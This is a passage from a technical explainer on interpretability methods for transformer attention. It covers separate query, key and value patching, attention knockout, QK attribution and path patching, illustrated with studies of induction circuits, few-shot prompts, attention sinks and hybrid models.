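Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patched queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model sees a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and answers a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The image comes before the question. The donor and recipient images contain the same shapes in a different order, with eight different letters, and the two questions ask about different shapes. Here is a pair of this kind, with invented letters:

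| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, E | star |
| Donor | square, F | circle, G | star, H | heart, M | heart |

Without a patch, the recipient run answers A and the donor run answers M. If a patch transfers only the request for a heart, the model should find the heart in the recipient's image and answer B. If it transfers only the donor's layout, in which the star is in panel 3, the answer should be C. If it transfers the location computed in the donor run, panel 4, the answer should be E. Comparing only the logits of A and M would miss all three outcomes.

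The query patch replaces a head's query at the shape word in the question. The key patch recomputes that head's scores for the image positions from the recipient's query and the donor's image keys, and changes nothing else, so the head's values and its scores for text positions stay the same. The value patch keeps the head's attention weights $\alpha_s$ and corrects its output $o$ for the new values:

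$$o + \sum_{s} \alpha_s\,(v_s^{\text{new}} - v_s)$$

Gandikota and colleagues ranked the heads on one set of prompt pairs, used a second set to choose how many to patch, and measured the results on 500 further pairs. They did the same at the colon after "Answer", where the model produces the letter.

| What the heads take from the donor run | Reader position | Answer in the example | Share of cases |
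|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, 8 heads | shape word | B | 81.0% |
| Image keys, 8 heads | shape word | C | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys, 10 heads | shape word | E | 95.0% |
| Image values, 16 heads | shape word | A (no change) | 95.4% |
| Queries, 32 heads | final colon | E | 74.0% |
| Image values, the same 32 heads | final colon | F | 93.7% |

At the shape word, the queries encode the request and the image keys encode the layout. Together they determine the location, which the model passes to the final colon. There, the heads' queries determine which panel the heads attend to, and the image values supply the letter. Changing equally large random sets of heads had almost no effect.

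The 95.4% for image values at the shape word shows that these 16 heads don't pass on the letter. It doesn't test whether their values carry the location, because the panels are in the same places in both images. A value that encodes only "panel 4" is therefore the same in both runs, and swapping it does nothing. Better evidence comes from replacing the whole outputs of the 16 heads, which moved the answer to E in 85.9% of cases. When Gandikota and colleagues kept that patch but held the 32 heads' queries at the final colon as they were before the patch, the answer went back to A in 98.4% of cases. The location therefore affects the answer through those queries.

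The query patch at the shape word was also less clean than the table suggests, because in 8.1% of cases it moved the answer to the donor's location, which a request for a heart alone can't do. The model works out the location at this same position while the heads are running, so queries in the later layers already contain part of the result. When the researchers favoured heads that transferred the request without the location, they needed 128 heads instead of 8, but the patch then moved the request in 94.5% of cases and the location in none. A query patch thus tests what information is being requested at that position and layer, and earlier heads at the same position may already have retrieved some of it.

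In two of their other tests, the result depended heavily on which token position was doing the reading. For a question about "the red star", patching the queries at "red" changed only the colour the model searched for in 78.6% of cases, and patching them at "star" changed only the shape in 85.9%. The other test used questions with several answers, which the model lists from left to right. In the donor image, the last letter the model had written was one panel further to the right. When 16 heads at that letter's position in the answer read the donor's image keys, the model skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases. A matching change for the first letter written left the next answer unchanged in at least 96.4% of cases. If the researchers had changed the image keys for all positions at once, they couldn't have found out which written letter the model uses to keep track of where it is in the image.

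### Few-shot examples and the last token

In a few-shot prompt, which shows a few input-output pairs and then a new input, many later tokens also attend to the same keys and values. Certain heads at the last token collect a function vector, a direction that makes the model perform the task when researchers add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. But tokens in later examples also attend to earlier examples, so a lasting change to one example's key would alter the model's representations of the examples after it as well.

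In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed keys and values only as read by the last token, and replaced queries only at that token. They studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with particular attention to ambiguous prompts. In a past-tense task, for example, "let → let" could also be an instruction to copy the word, while "make → made" shows that the verb should change to the past tense. The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples.

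To test whether the examples' keys cause this preference, Wang and colleagues kept the last token's query fixed and gave the ambiguous examples keys from clear ones in other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position, with more weight on later examples. Giving ambiguous keys to the clear examples had a similar effect. Swapping in both directions is a useful control because the last token could simply attend more to any key from a different prompt. They also cut the attention between examples during this test, so that each key depended only on its own example.

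With that attention intact, the preference became stronger. On ten-example past-tense prompts, the share of attention going to the clear examples rose from 32% to 61%. Seeing earlier examples could improve the function vector by directing the last token's attention better or by changing what each example passes on. The researchers separated these explanations with four runs, in which the queries and keys came from a model with or without attention between examples, and so did the values. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy that the resulting function vector achieves, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and $b$ is 1 if the values do. The contribution of queries and keys is then

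$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

and the values have a matching formula. If accuracy is 40% with neither, 60% with queries and keys only, 50% with values only and 80% with both (invented numbers), queries and keys contribute the average of 20 and 30 points, which is 25. The values contribute 15, and the two add up to the full gain of 40. Averaging matters because each change may help more when the other is already there.

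Wang and colleagues tried 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and order. Queries and keys contributed at least 5 percentage points in 146 of them, and values did in 56. Values contributed that much without queries and keys doing so in only three. On ordinary tasks, neither contributed that much in 48 of 90 combinations, so the evidence that context affects routing comes mostly from ambiguous prompts.

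The four runs change queries and keys together, so they can't show which matters more. To test the query separately, Wang and colleagues patched only the last token's query. When the new query came from a prompt with examples of an unrelated task, attention on most ambiguous tasks shifted from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones. When it came from a prompt in which only the new input differed, the last token mainly attended less to the examples overall. The last token's query must therefore already contain information about the examples, which the token can only have collected in earlier layers. In capitalisation tasks, however, the new input had more influence on which examples the heads attended to most.

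### The value carried and the routing

A head can attend heavily to a position that passes on nothing. An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of the attention from many others. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied sinks in vision transformers and small trained models. These models have two-way attention, so the left-to-right limits of a causal model don't apply, but queries, keys and values have the same roles as in a language model.

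They used two kinds of intervention. In the first, they replaced the sink's value and kept the attention weights fixed. In the second, they left all the values alone, set the weight on the sink to zero and scaled up the others so that they again added up to 1. (Blocking attention has complications of its own, which a later section covers.)

One small model's task was to leave some of its 32 tokens unchanged and set the rest to zero. The tokens to be left unchanged put 99.3% of their attention on the sink, whose value was about 125 times smaller than an ordinary one. Setting that value to zero left the error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500. Removing the attention to the sink raised the error to 0.144. The model therefore needs no information from the sink, but it does need to route attention there, because attention has to go somewhere and the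 sink's value is too small to do harm. A researcher who only blocked attention might have concluded that the sink supplies important information.

A second model, with two layers, had to pick one token and add a transformed copy of it to all positions. Attention concentrated on the chosen token in both layers. Zeroing that token's value raised the error from 0.048 to 4.37 in layer 1 and to 3.07 in layer 2. Fesser and colleagues then swapped in the value of the token chosen in a different input and measured the error against the correct output for that token. The swap cut this error from 1.91 to 0.23 in layer 2, but only to 1.87 in layer 1. The model therefore needs the value in both layers, but only the layer 2 value carries the content that it copies, which zeroing alone couldn't have shown.

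Large pretrained vision transformers had both kinds of sink. Some behaved like the harmless destination in the first model. At others, zeroing the value changed the output a lot, but replacing it with a sink value from a different image changed the output much less than replacing it with an ordinary value. These sinks seem to contribute roughly the same thing for every image, so Fesser and colleagues are cautious about saying that they spread information specific to one image.

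### Query heads that share keys and values

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, to shrink the KV cache. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) studies two models with 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values per layer, and one with 32 query heads and 8 sets. In the first two, changing one stored key affects the attention scores of seven query heads at every later token position.

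The number of heads that can be scored separately therefore depends on which vector is scored. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), which attributes biased answers to individual heads, points out that scoring the value vectors of Qwen-2.5-7B would give only 4 distinct scores per layer. Getting 28 requires scoring each head's attention output, which also depends on the head's own query.

Gandikota and colleagues avoided the problem by recomputing a single head's scores with the donor's keys. In their model, four query heads share each set of keys, so the other three kept using the original keys. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* instead patches head outputs, which are separate for each query head. It uses TransformerLens, a software library that copies the shared key and value matrices for each query head, so a researcher can also patch one head's copy.

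Such a patch is a legitimate test of one head, but no change to the source position's residual stream could reproduce it, because every head in the group would receive the new key. To test what would happen if the source had been different, the experimenter should change the key for all the heads that share it. The one-head patch is better for finding out which head uses the key. A patch to the head's output also identifies the head, but, as in the two-source example, it can't show whether the search or the content made the difference.

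### What fixed attention weights leave untested

Some circuit-tracing methods record the attention weights in one run and treat them as constants. This makes it much easier to calculate the effect of one part of the model on another, because with fixed weights an attention output is a weighted sum of values. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, fixes the weights this way and notes that the resulting circuits show where information flows but not why the model attends where it does.

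In the two-source example, fixing the weights at 0.88 and 0.12 guarantees that changing the query or the keys has no effect on the output, which stays at 8.81. A change to a source's residual stream can still act through the value, but the method ignores any effect it would have had through the key. If a task mainly requires the model to find the right source, the resulting diagram shows the answer being moved from that source but not how the model chose the source.

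Researchers at Anthropic had this problem with their attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features influence one another and the output. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a strong connection from the letter B in the prompt to the answer B, but it didn't show why the model had picked B over A or C. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing explanation with a method they call QK attribution, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

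They start from a description of each residual stream state as a sum of features, directions that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) has found and that often have a recognisable meaning. If feature $f$ has direction $u_f$ and strength $c_f(i)$ at position $i$, the score before scaling is

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} c_f(i)\,c_g(j)\,(u_f W_Q)\cdot(u_g W_K) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

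Each term pairs one feature at the reader position with one at the source position. Sorting the terms by size shows which matches raised or lowered the score most. The method also records how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, so researchers know which heads' scores to look at.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature in the keys at the tokens of option B. They tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the reader position had features for multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's choice by weakening the "correct answer" feature in the keys of option B and adding it to those of A or C.

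The result was more surprising for a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. With fixed weights, the graphs for "yellow" and "red" both had strong connections from "banana" to the colour word, with no clear difference in the features involved, but different heads carried the connections. Yellow combined with banana raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of a second group, and red did the reverse. The researchers then edited the query side at "yellow", adding a feature for red and reducing one for yellow, while the keys and values at "banana" stayed the same. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

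The query and key sides of a match can also differ in importance. When Claude completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit", suppressing the feature for "opposite" in the queries made the model predict words for "small" instead of "grand". Suppressing the feature for adjectives in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. A single attention score often combines several such matches, so removing one may not redirect the head.

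Steering these features often required changing many heads at once. In a test of induction, the pattern-completion behaviour in the "Anna Oslo" example, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a source, heads in later layers start attending to it. When they fixed the attention weights of the heads they weren't steering, they had to steer fewer than half as many. Fixing attention weights can therefore be a helpful control, as long as the weights of the heads under study can still change.

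In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for the matching parts of queries and keys without a dictionary of features. They compare a query with a key that matches it in one chosen respect and with a key that doesn't, while holding everything else constant. The difference, averaged over many examples, shows the directions in which that match takes place. They checked this on small trained heads that had to find one of 16 sources by two hidden properties. Exchanging the relevant parts of two sources' keys moved all of the attention from one source to the other, while exchanging random parts of the same size moved far less. The method can find only properties that the researcher chose to contrast, and its results are harder to interpret when a head represents several properties in the same few dimensions.

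The number of reader-source pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, which is a practical obstacle for all such methods. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of pairs by training the model to attend to few positions. Accounting for 90% of the influence in an attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs in its sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. The method then traces the causes of both the query and the key in each remaining pair.

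Fully explaining one score doesn't explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes the weight depend on all the other scores too. In the two-source example, the second source gained weight although its own score stayed at 0, so a list of the terms in that score would be the same before and after the change. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate the terms for the competing positions, including negative ones, but they still have to search by hand for those that lowered a competitor's score.

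## A worked case: testing an induction circuit

Suppose our hypothesis is that a two-layer model uses an induction circuit to complete "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna" with "Oslo". A head in the first layer carries "Anna" from position 1 to position 2, where the name becomes part of the key. The query at position 5 also contains "Anna", so a head in the second layer matches it to that key and copies the value at position 2, which contains "Oslo". The table gives a test of each step.

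| Step | What to replace | Donor prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | State at position 2 after layer 1 | Clara Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna | no clear winner |
| Matching, query side | Layer 2 query at position 5 | Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Ben | Rome |
| Matching, key side | Layer 2 keys at positions 2 and 4 | Ben Oslo … Anna Rome … Anna | Rome |
| Copying | Layer 2 value at position 2 | Anna Lima … Ben Rome … Anna | Lima |

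The head has to attend to "Oslo" to predict the right token, so the key at "Oslo" has to contain the name "Anna". If the head attended to the first "Anna", at position 1, it would copy the value there and predict the wrong token. Replacing the layer 2 key at position 1 should therefore change almost nothing. A researcher who tested only that position, because the sought word appears there, might conclude that the model doesn't match names at all.

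Replacing the whole state at position 1 after layer 1 is again too late to have an effect. The same patch before layer 1 has an effect, but it amounts to changing the word in the prompt. Any mechanism that uses the name would break, so the result wouldn't show where the name goes next.

### The address is one token later

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested these positions in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 32 pairs. In a shortened example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right continuation is 3. They then corrupted the first token of the relevant pair, much like replacing the first "Anna" with "Clara", and restored the original state at one position at the input to the second layer.

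In the widest attention model, the corruption cut the probability of the right answer from 100% to about 5%. Restoring the first token of the pair left it at 5%, and restoring the final token left it at 4%. Restoring the second token of the pair, which corresponds to "Oslo", brought it back to 100%.

Restoring the state at the final token did not bring the answer back, which is also evidence against the other mechanism that could produce "Oslo", in which a first-layer head at position 5 finds the earlier "Anna" and records its position. If the model worked this way, the state at position 5 would already contain that position after layer 1, and restoring the state would have recovered the answer.

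The position to intervene on is exactly one token later only because the two tokens in each pair are adjacent. Arora and colleagues also built a task modelled on sentence structure, where the distance between the two related tokens varies. The attention models still stored the link mainly at the answer's position.

Other architectures can use other positions. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent memory (a running summary that the model updates token by token), restoring the final token recovered the answer, because the first layer had already retrieved it. Looking inside the layers, the researchers found that nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task moved the first token's information to the token after the pair ("Ben" in the running example). So the position is worth rechecking before you reuse a test on a new kind of model.

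### Three probes and their donor prompts

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested all three steps in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, using "Anna Oslo" as their example. The title means that the preceding token supplies the information in the key, not that the key vector equals that token's embedding. Most of their models are hybrids, in which a few full-attention layers alternate with layers that use a recurrent memory or a sliding window. They trained small models for controlled tests, trained larger ones with 79 million and 318 million parameters on web text, and studied two released Qwen models with 4 billion parameters.

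Each probe starts from a prompt that works and measures how much a patch lowers the margin, here logit(Oslo) − logit(Rome). For carrying and matching, the patch replaces what one layer adds to the state at one position with a vector rescaled to the size of the original addition.

The carrying probe patches position 2 from a donor prompt with a different name before the city, such as "Clara Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna". The city is the same in both runs, so a drop in the margin suggests that losing the original name caused it. In the hybrids, the drop was concentrated in the recurrent or windowed layers before a full-attention layer.

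The test of matching uses a donor prompt with the names swapped, "Ben Oslo … Anna Rome … Anna", and patches position 5. The effect was concentrated in the full-attention layer, but this test doesn't isolate the query. In the donor run, that layer reads from "Rome", so its output at position 5 already includes the retrieved city. A large effect shows that the layer does the retrieval at that position, but the patch inserts the combined result of matching and copying. If the query depends only on the word "Anna", it is the same in both runs, and patching it alone would have no effect.

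The copying test is cleaner because it changes only the values the head uses to compute its output at position 5. The head's query, keys and attention weights stay as they were in the original run. The new values come from a donor prompt with two new cities, as in "Anna Lima … Ben Cairo … Anna".

They ran the matching and copying probes on single heads in eight cases, covering sliding-window hybrids, recurrent hybrids and ordinary transformers. In every case, the same head had the largest effect on both probes. Some agreement is expected, because both probes replace what a head delivers to position 5. That head did not always have the highest attention weight, so attention weights alone can point to the wrong head.

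### Breaking the address and restoring the key

The main experiment tests the link between carrying and matching. Cheng and colleagues disrupted carrying around the source position in the layers below a full-attention layer. Then, inside the full-attention layer, they restored one vector from the undisturbed run: the key at "Oslo", the value at "Oslo", the query at the final "Anna", or a key at some other position.

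| Model | Margin lost | Regained with source key | Recovery | With source value | With query | With a key elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 layers | 4.42 | 4.42 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.00 | −1.10 |
| Small, 4 layers | 6.49 | 6.37 | 98.2% | 0.17 | 0.00 | −1.25 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79M | 2.71 | 2.68 | 98.9% | at most 0.06 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318M | 2.22 | 1.84 | 83.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
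| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 98.3% | 0.03 | 0.01 | not reported |

The researchers scored two sliding-window hybrids by the loss on the correct token instead of the margin. Restoring the source key fully recovered both models, while the other restorations changed their loss by 0.03 or less.

I put most weight on the comparison between key and value, because both vectors come from the same position. If the disruption had damaged the information about Oslo, restoring the value should have helped. It hardly did, so the disruption had instead kept the final "Anna" from attending to that position. This is good evidence that the carried name acts through the key.

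The zeros for the query are much weaker evidence. Position 5 comes long after the disrupted position, and before the full-attention layer the disruption could reach it only through the recurrent memory or a chain of windows. The query was therefore probably almost the same in both runs, so intervening on it would have had little effect even if the query mattered.

Another of their experiments shows that the query does matter. They took a small model that could match only identical words and retrained just the embeddings of 16 adjectives, until "pleasant" retrieved the label next to "wonderful". Accuracy on this task rose from 36% to 100%. Copying only the keys from the retrained model into the original one raised accuracy to 51%, copying only the query raised it to 62%, and copying both raised it to 100%. Copying the values left it at 36%. As in the earlier example where both vectors differ,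 patching only the query or only the keys understates the effect.

Keys at other positions can also matter if they match the query. When 15 of the 16 records in a prompt had an adjective of the same category as the correct record's but a different answer, a model of this kind found the exact match only 21% of the time. Replacing the keys of those 15 records with keys from records of another category raised accuracy to 100%, while replacing their values left it at 21%. The reverse swap, which put same-category keys into a prompt that had worked, caused the failure. An experimenter who examined only the correct record's key would have missed the cause.

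The 83.1% for the 318M model adds together results from restoring layers separately. After one disruption, restoring the source key in layer 7 regained 1.33 and restoring it in layer 11 regained 0.51. Restoring both at once could regain more or less than 1.84, since the two layers may depend on each other or be redundant. A separate test with a single full-attention layer, scored by loss, gave 80.5%, so roughly a fifth of the damage in this model seems to act through something other than that layer's key.

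### What the hybrids leave open

Every model in the restoration experiment is a hybrid, including Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen describes the 4B model's 32 layers as eight groups, each with three recurrent layers followed by one full-attention layer. The restoration test used the boundary between layer 18, which is recurrent, and layer 19, which has full attention, counting from 0.

Such boundaries make the experiment easy to set up, because carrying has to happen mostly on one side and the long-distance match on the other. In an ordinary transformer, any layer can do either, and several layers may carry the name or search for it. The researchers mapped where the steps take place in full-attention models, including Qwen3-4B, and compared how early in training they develop. But they didn't report a restoration test on such a model, so we can't infer from the 98.3% how much a restored key would recover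 in an ordinary transformer of that size.

Hybrids can also retrieve the answer through recurrent memory alone, which ordinary transformers lack. In a small two-layer model, Cheng and colleagues varied how long the memory retained information and how strongly the model used it. Recall was 93% at the weakest setting and 98% at the strongest, so a recall test would barely distinguish the two models. At the weakest setting, the carrying probe lowered the margin by 7.07. At the strongest, it had no effect, but patching the recurrent layer's contribution at the final token lowered the margin by 24.67.

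Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a related route in released hybrids. Their prompts require two steps. For example, the model must work out where the ball is from the facts that it belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. They wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer matching the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. Those layers cannot use an attention key, so no key patch can test what they retrieve. Attention still contributed most, accounting for 86% of the shift to the answer in one of the models, Nemotron-H, on this task.

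*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) offers some evidence for the carrying step in ordinary transformers of about a billion parameters. It removes eight or nine heads that attend to the previous token and measures how often the model completes a repeated random pattern. In Pythia 1B, removing these heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads raised it slightly to 4.40%. OLMo 1B gave a similar result. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30% without the chosen heads, but it also fell to 1.30% without random ones, so much of the drop wasn't specific to the chosen heads. The starting accuracies are also very low. Because the ablation removes the heads at every position, it can't show that the name has to arrive at "Oslo".

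### Earlier tests of the simple story

Older tests on small attention-only models addressed the harder question of whether these three steps account for everything the induction heads contribute on ordinary text. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, two of which looked like induction heads. They used path patching to feed input from another, randomly chosen text into every path that was unimportant under the hypothesis.

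On their scale, 100% means that the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. Applied to the running example, they tested these claims:

- The value at "Oslo" depends only on the word "Oslo". This explained 64.1%.
- The query at the final "Anna" depends only on that word. This explained 48.7%.
- The key at "Oslo" depends only on what one previous-token head puts there. This explained about 53%.

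All three claims together explained only 28.2%. Much of the rest came from other first-layer heads, several of which attend to their own position and add a transformed copy of the word there. The induction heads had learned to use these copies. Including them, along with what other heads read from the previous token, raised the figure to 48.6%. Letting both the query and the key depend on the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%, because the model was matching short phrases as well as single words.

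Another part of the gap arose because one of the two heads also attended to words that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the current word matched anything before them. Adding routes for this non-induction behavior brought the final figure to 73.5%.

Causal scrubbing, a more general method that also replaces everything considered unimportant under a hypothesis, gave similar results on a model of the same design. The simple hypothesis recovered 35% of the induction heads' contribution, and the query was again the weakest part, at 51% when tested alone. A revised hypothesis that included the last three tokens, heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word, and odd behaviour around quotation marks recovered 89%. These percentages are higher partly because the test covered only tokens after which induction tends to help, and because it compared average losses, so errors in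 opposite directions could cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the absolute difference on each token, which prevents this.

The 28.2% is consistent with the 98.3%. In the restoration experiment, the researchers chose prompts that call for induction, broke one step and checked whether one vector restored the difference between two candidate answers. A model can pass that test while its heads use many other inputs and do other jobs on ordinary text. The restoration result supports the claim that the name acts through the key at "Oslo", but it doesn't rule out other inputs to that key.

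### When the address needs more than one token

"Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome" shows why a model might match several tokens. Both cities follow "chose", so a key that contained only the preceding token couldn't tell them apart. To distinguish them, the model has to move information about each name two positions forward, to the city.

Cheng and colleagues tested this in a small model where one layer writes the keys and another reads them. When the name lay outside the writing layer's window, accuracy was about 49%. Swapping the two names changed the right answer but not the keys, values or queries that the reading layer used, so accuracy couldn't have been much higher. When the name lay inside the window, accuracy was 100%, and cutting the link from the name to the city lowered it to about 50%. Restoring the city's key then returned accuracy to 100%, while restoring its value had no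 effect.

Deeper models can pass the name along in stages, but sliding windows limit how far it can travel. In a 79M hybrid, three layers with a window of two tokens come before the first full-attention layer, so information can travel at most three positions in those three layers. In those layers, changing the token three positions before the answer lowered the margin by 0.84, and changing the token four positions before it had no effect.

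The right position to patch depends on the layer. The first transfer carries "Anna" into the state at "chose", and the second carries it into the state at "Oslo". In a small hybrid with damaged context, restoring the token in between raised the margin from 0.68 to 5.60, but had no effect when the researchers blocked the transfer from that token to the next. A patch at "chose" can therefore change which city the model finds only if it is applied before the second transfer.

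## Cutting or replacing a single attention connection

A changed key or value can affect every later reader, so researchers who want to test one read alone intervene on a single attention connection, specified by its layer, head, source position and reader position. A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ connections per head, because the source can't come after the reader. The five-token example has 15 per head, or 2,160 across GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

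Researchers can cut a connection, so that the reader position receives nothing from the source position, or replace the key or value it delivers with one from a donor run. Neither intervention changes the source's own state.

### Attention knockout

To cut a connection from source $j$ to reader $i$, researchers set the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. The weight $a_{ij}$ becomes zero, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1:

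$$a'_{im} = \frac{a_{im}}{1-a_{ij}} \quad \text{for } m \ne j$$

In the earlier example, position 5 gave a weight of 0.78 to "Oslo" and 0.11 to "Rome". Cutting the connection to "Oslo" raises the weight on "Rome" to 0.48, so the head delivers less of the right city and also more of the wrong one. If $\bar v$ is the average of the other values under the new weights, the cut changes the weighted sum of values by

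$$a_{ij}\,(\bar v - v_j)$$

Cutting a connection with a tiny attention weight has little effect, as with a value patch. If the weight was close to 1, the head's output becomes an average over positions that had received almost no weight.

Only pairs with $j \le i$ can be cut, because the causal mask already blocks the rest. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), who proposed attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, reverse this condition. They block position $r$ from attending to position $c$ and require $r \le c$, although their mask allows only $c \le r$. They also call the attending position the "source", which can cause confusion when comparing papers.

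### How information gets around a cut

Suppose position 1 holds a city, position 2 a comma, and position 3 makes the prediction. In the second layer, the value at position 1 is 8 for Oslo and 0 for Lima. The comma has read position 1 in the first layer, so its own second-layer value is 4 for Oslo and 0 for Lima. Position 3 divides its attention equally between the two and predicts "Oslo" if it receives more than 2. With Oslo in the prompt, cuts have these effects:

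| Connection cut | Position 3 receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Oslo |
| From 1 to 3 in layer 2 | 4 | Oslo |
| From 1 to 2 in layer 1 | 4 | Oslo |
| Both | 0 | Lima |

The model can get the city only from position 1, yet neither cut alone changes the prediction. A null result from one cut shows that the prediction doesn't depend on that connection while the others stay open, but it doesn't show that the source is irrelevant. Cutting the connection from 1 to 3 in every layer wouldn't reveal the dependence on position 1 either, because the route through the comma doesn't use that connection.

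Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, found such a detour in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They asked questions about one image and added five irrelevant images, which lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 points. They then tried blocking different attention connections in layers 9 to 17. Stopping image tokens from attending to anything before their own image corrected 10% of the errors that the extra images had caused, but made 57% of the answers that had been right wrong. Stopping text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images in the same layers corrected 47% of the errors and made only 5% of the right answers wrong.

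Cutting the attention connections between images did not stop the question's tokens from attending to the irrelevant images and passing that information on. The readout position puts more than 90% of its attention on text, so testing only its direct connections to the images would probably also have missed much of the interference.

### When the last token receives a fact

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to study how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They cut the last token's connections to one group of positions at a time, in all heads across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J).

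Cutting the connections to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting those to the relation words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to take in the relation in earlier layers and the subject in later ones. This order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the text. Together with other tests, these results led to a three-step account: early MLPs add facts about the subject to the state at its last token, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the fact that fits the relation.

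Geva and colleagues used windows of layers because the last token may already have read the same information in an earlier layer. In GPT-2, cutting the connections to the relation words in just one layer made no significant difference, so testing only single layers could miss that the last token reads those words directly. Wider windows produce larger effects, but they locate the read less precisely and remove more of the model's normal input. They also still let information from the relation words reach the last token through other tokens, because they cut only the direct connections.

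When the researchers cut the connections to every subject token except the last, the prediction usually stayed the same. When they cut the connection to the last subject token and left a different one open, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. The word "Beats" can still affect the answer when its own connection is cut, because the model can carry its contribution through "Music", the only subject token that can attend to all the others.

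Position 1 caused a different problem, because cutting the connection to it hurt the prediction whichever token was there. With that connection left open, the largest effect of cutting the subject fell from 60% to 40%, and the effect of cutting the relation words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell from about 20% to less than 5%. Geva and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the first position. Position 1 may well be an attention sink, in which case cutting the connection to it hurts the prediction mainly by pushing attention elsewhere. Either way, it's sensible to repeat a knockout with position 1 left open.

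More recent work cuts connections in single heads and uses more closely matched controls. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied Qwen3-14B as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. When the model had to choose between similar codes, one head put 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of a rival code. Blocking that attention removed all of the head's effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to other, matched tokens removed none. This control is more informative than cutting random heads because both interventions disturb the same head.

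### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which replaces one route at a time, to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

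Their donor prompts have the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, so the donor run contains no signal that one person appears twice. To test whether one head affects the query of a later head, they proceed as follows:

1. Run both prompts normally and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the recipient prompt again with every head frozen at its recipient output, except the sending head, which gets its donor output. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation.
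3. Compute the query that the receiving head would now use, and save it. It has no effect on this run, because the receiving head's output is frozen too.
4. Run the recipient prompt once more with nothing frozen. Insert the saved query, recompute everything that depends on it, and measure the logit difference.

The same procedure works for a key or a value. For measuring a head's direct effect on the logits, the receiver is the final state at the readout position.

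When the other heads are frozen, a change in the sending head's output can reach the receiving head only through the residual stream and the MLPs, which don't move information between positions. The sending head's output and the receiving query, key or value must therefore be at the same position. A test across positions would always show no effect, even if the sending head normally affected the receiving head through a third head.

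Starting from the logits and working backwards, Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads. Its main parts are these:

| Heads | Reader | Main source | Where their output matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
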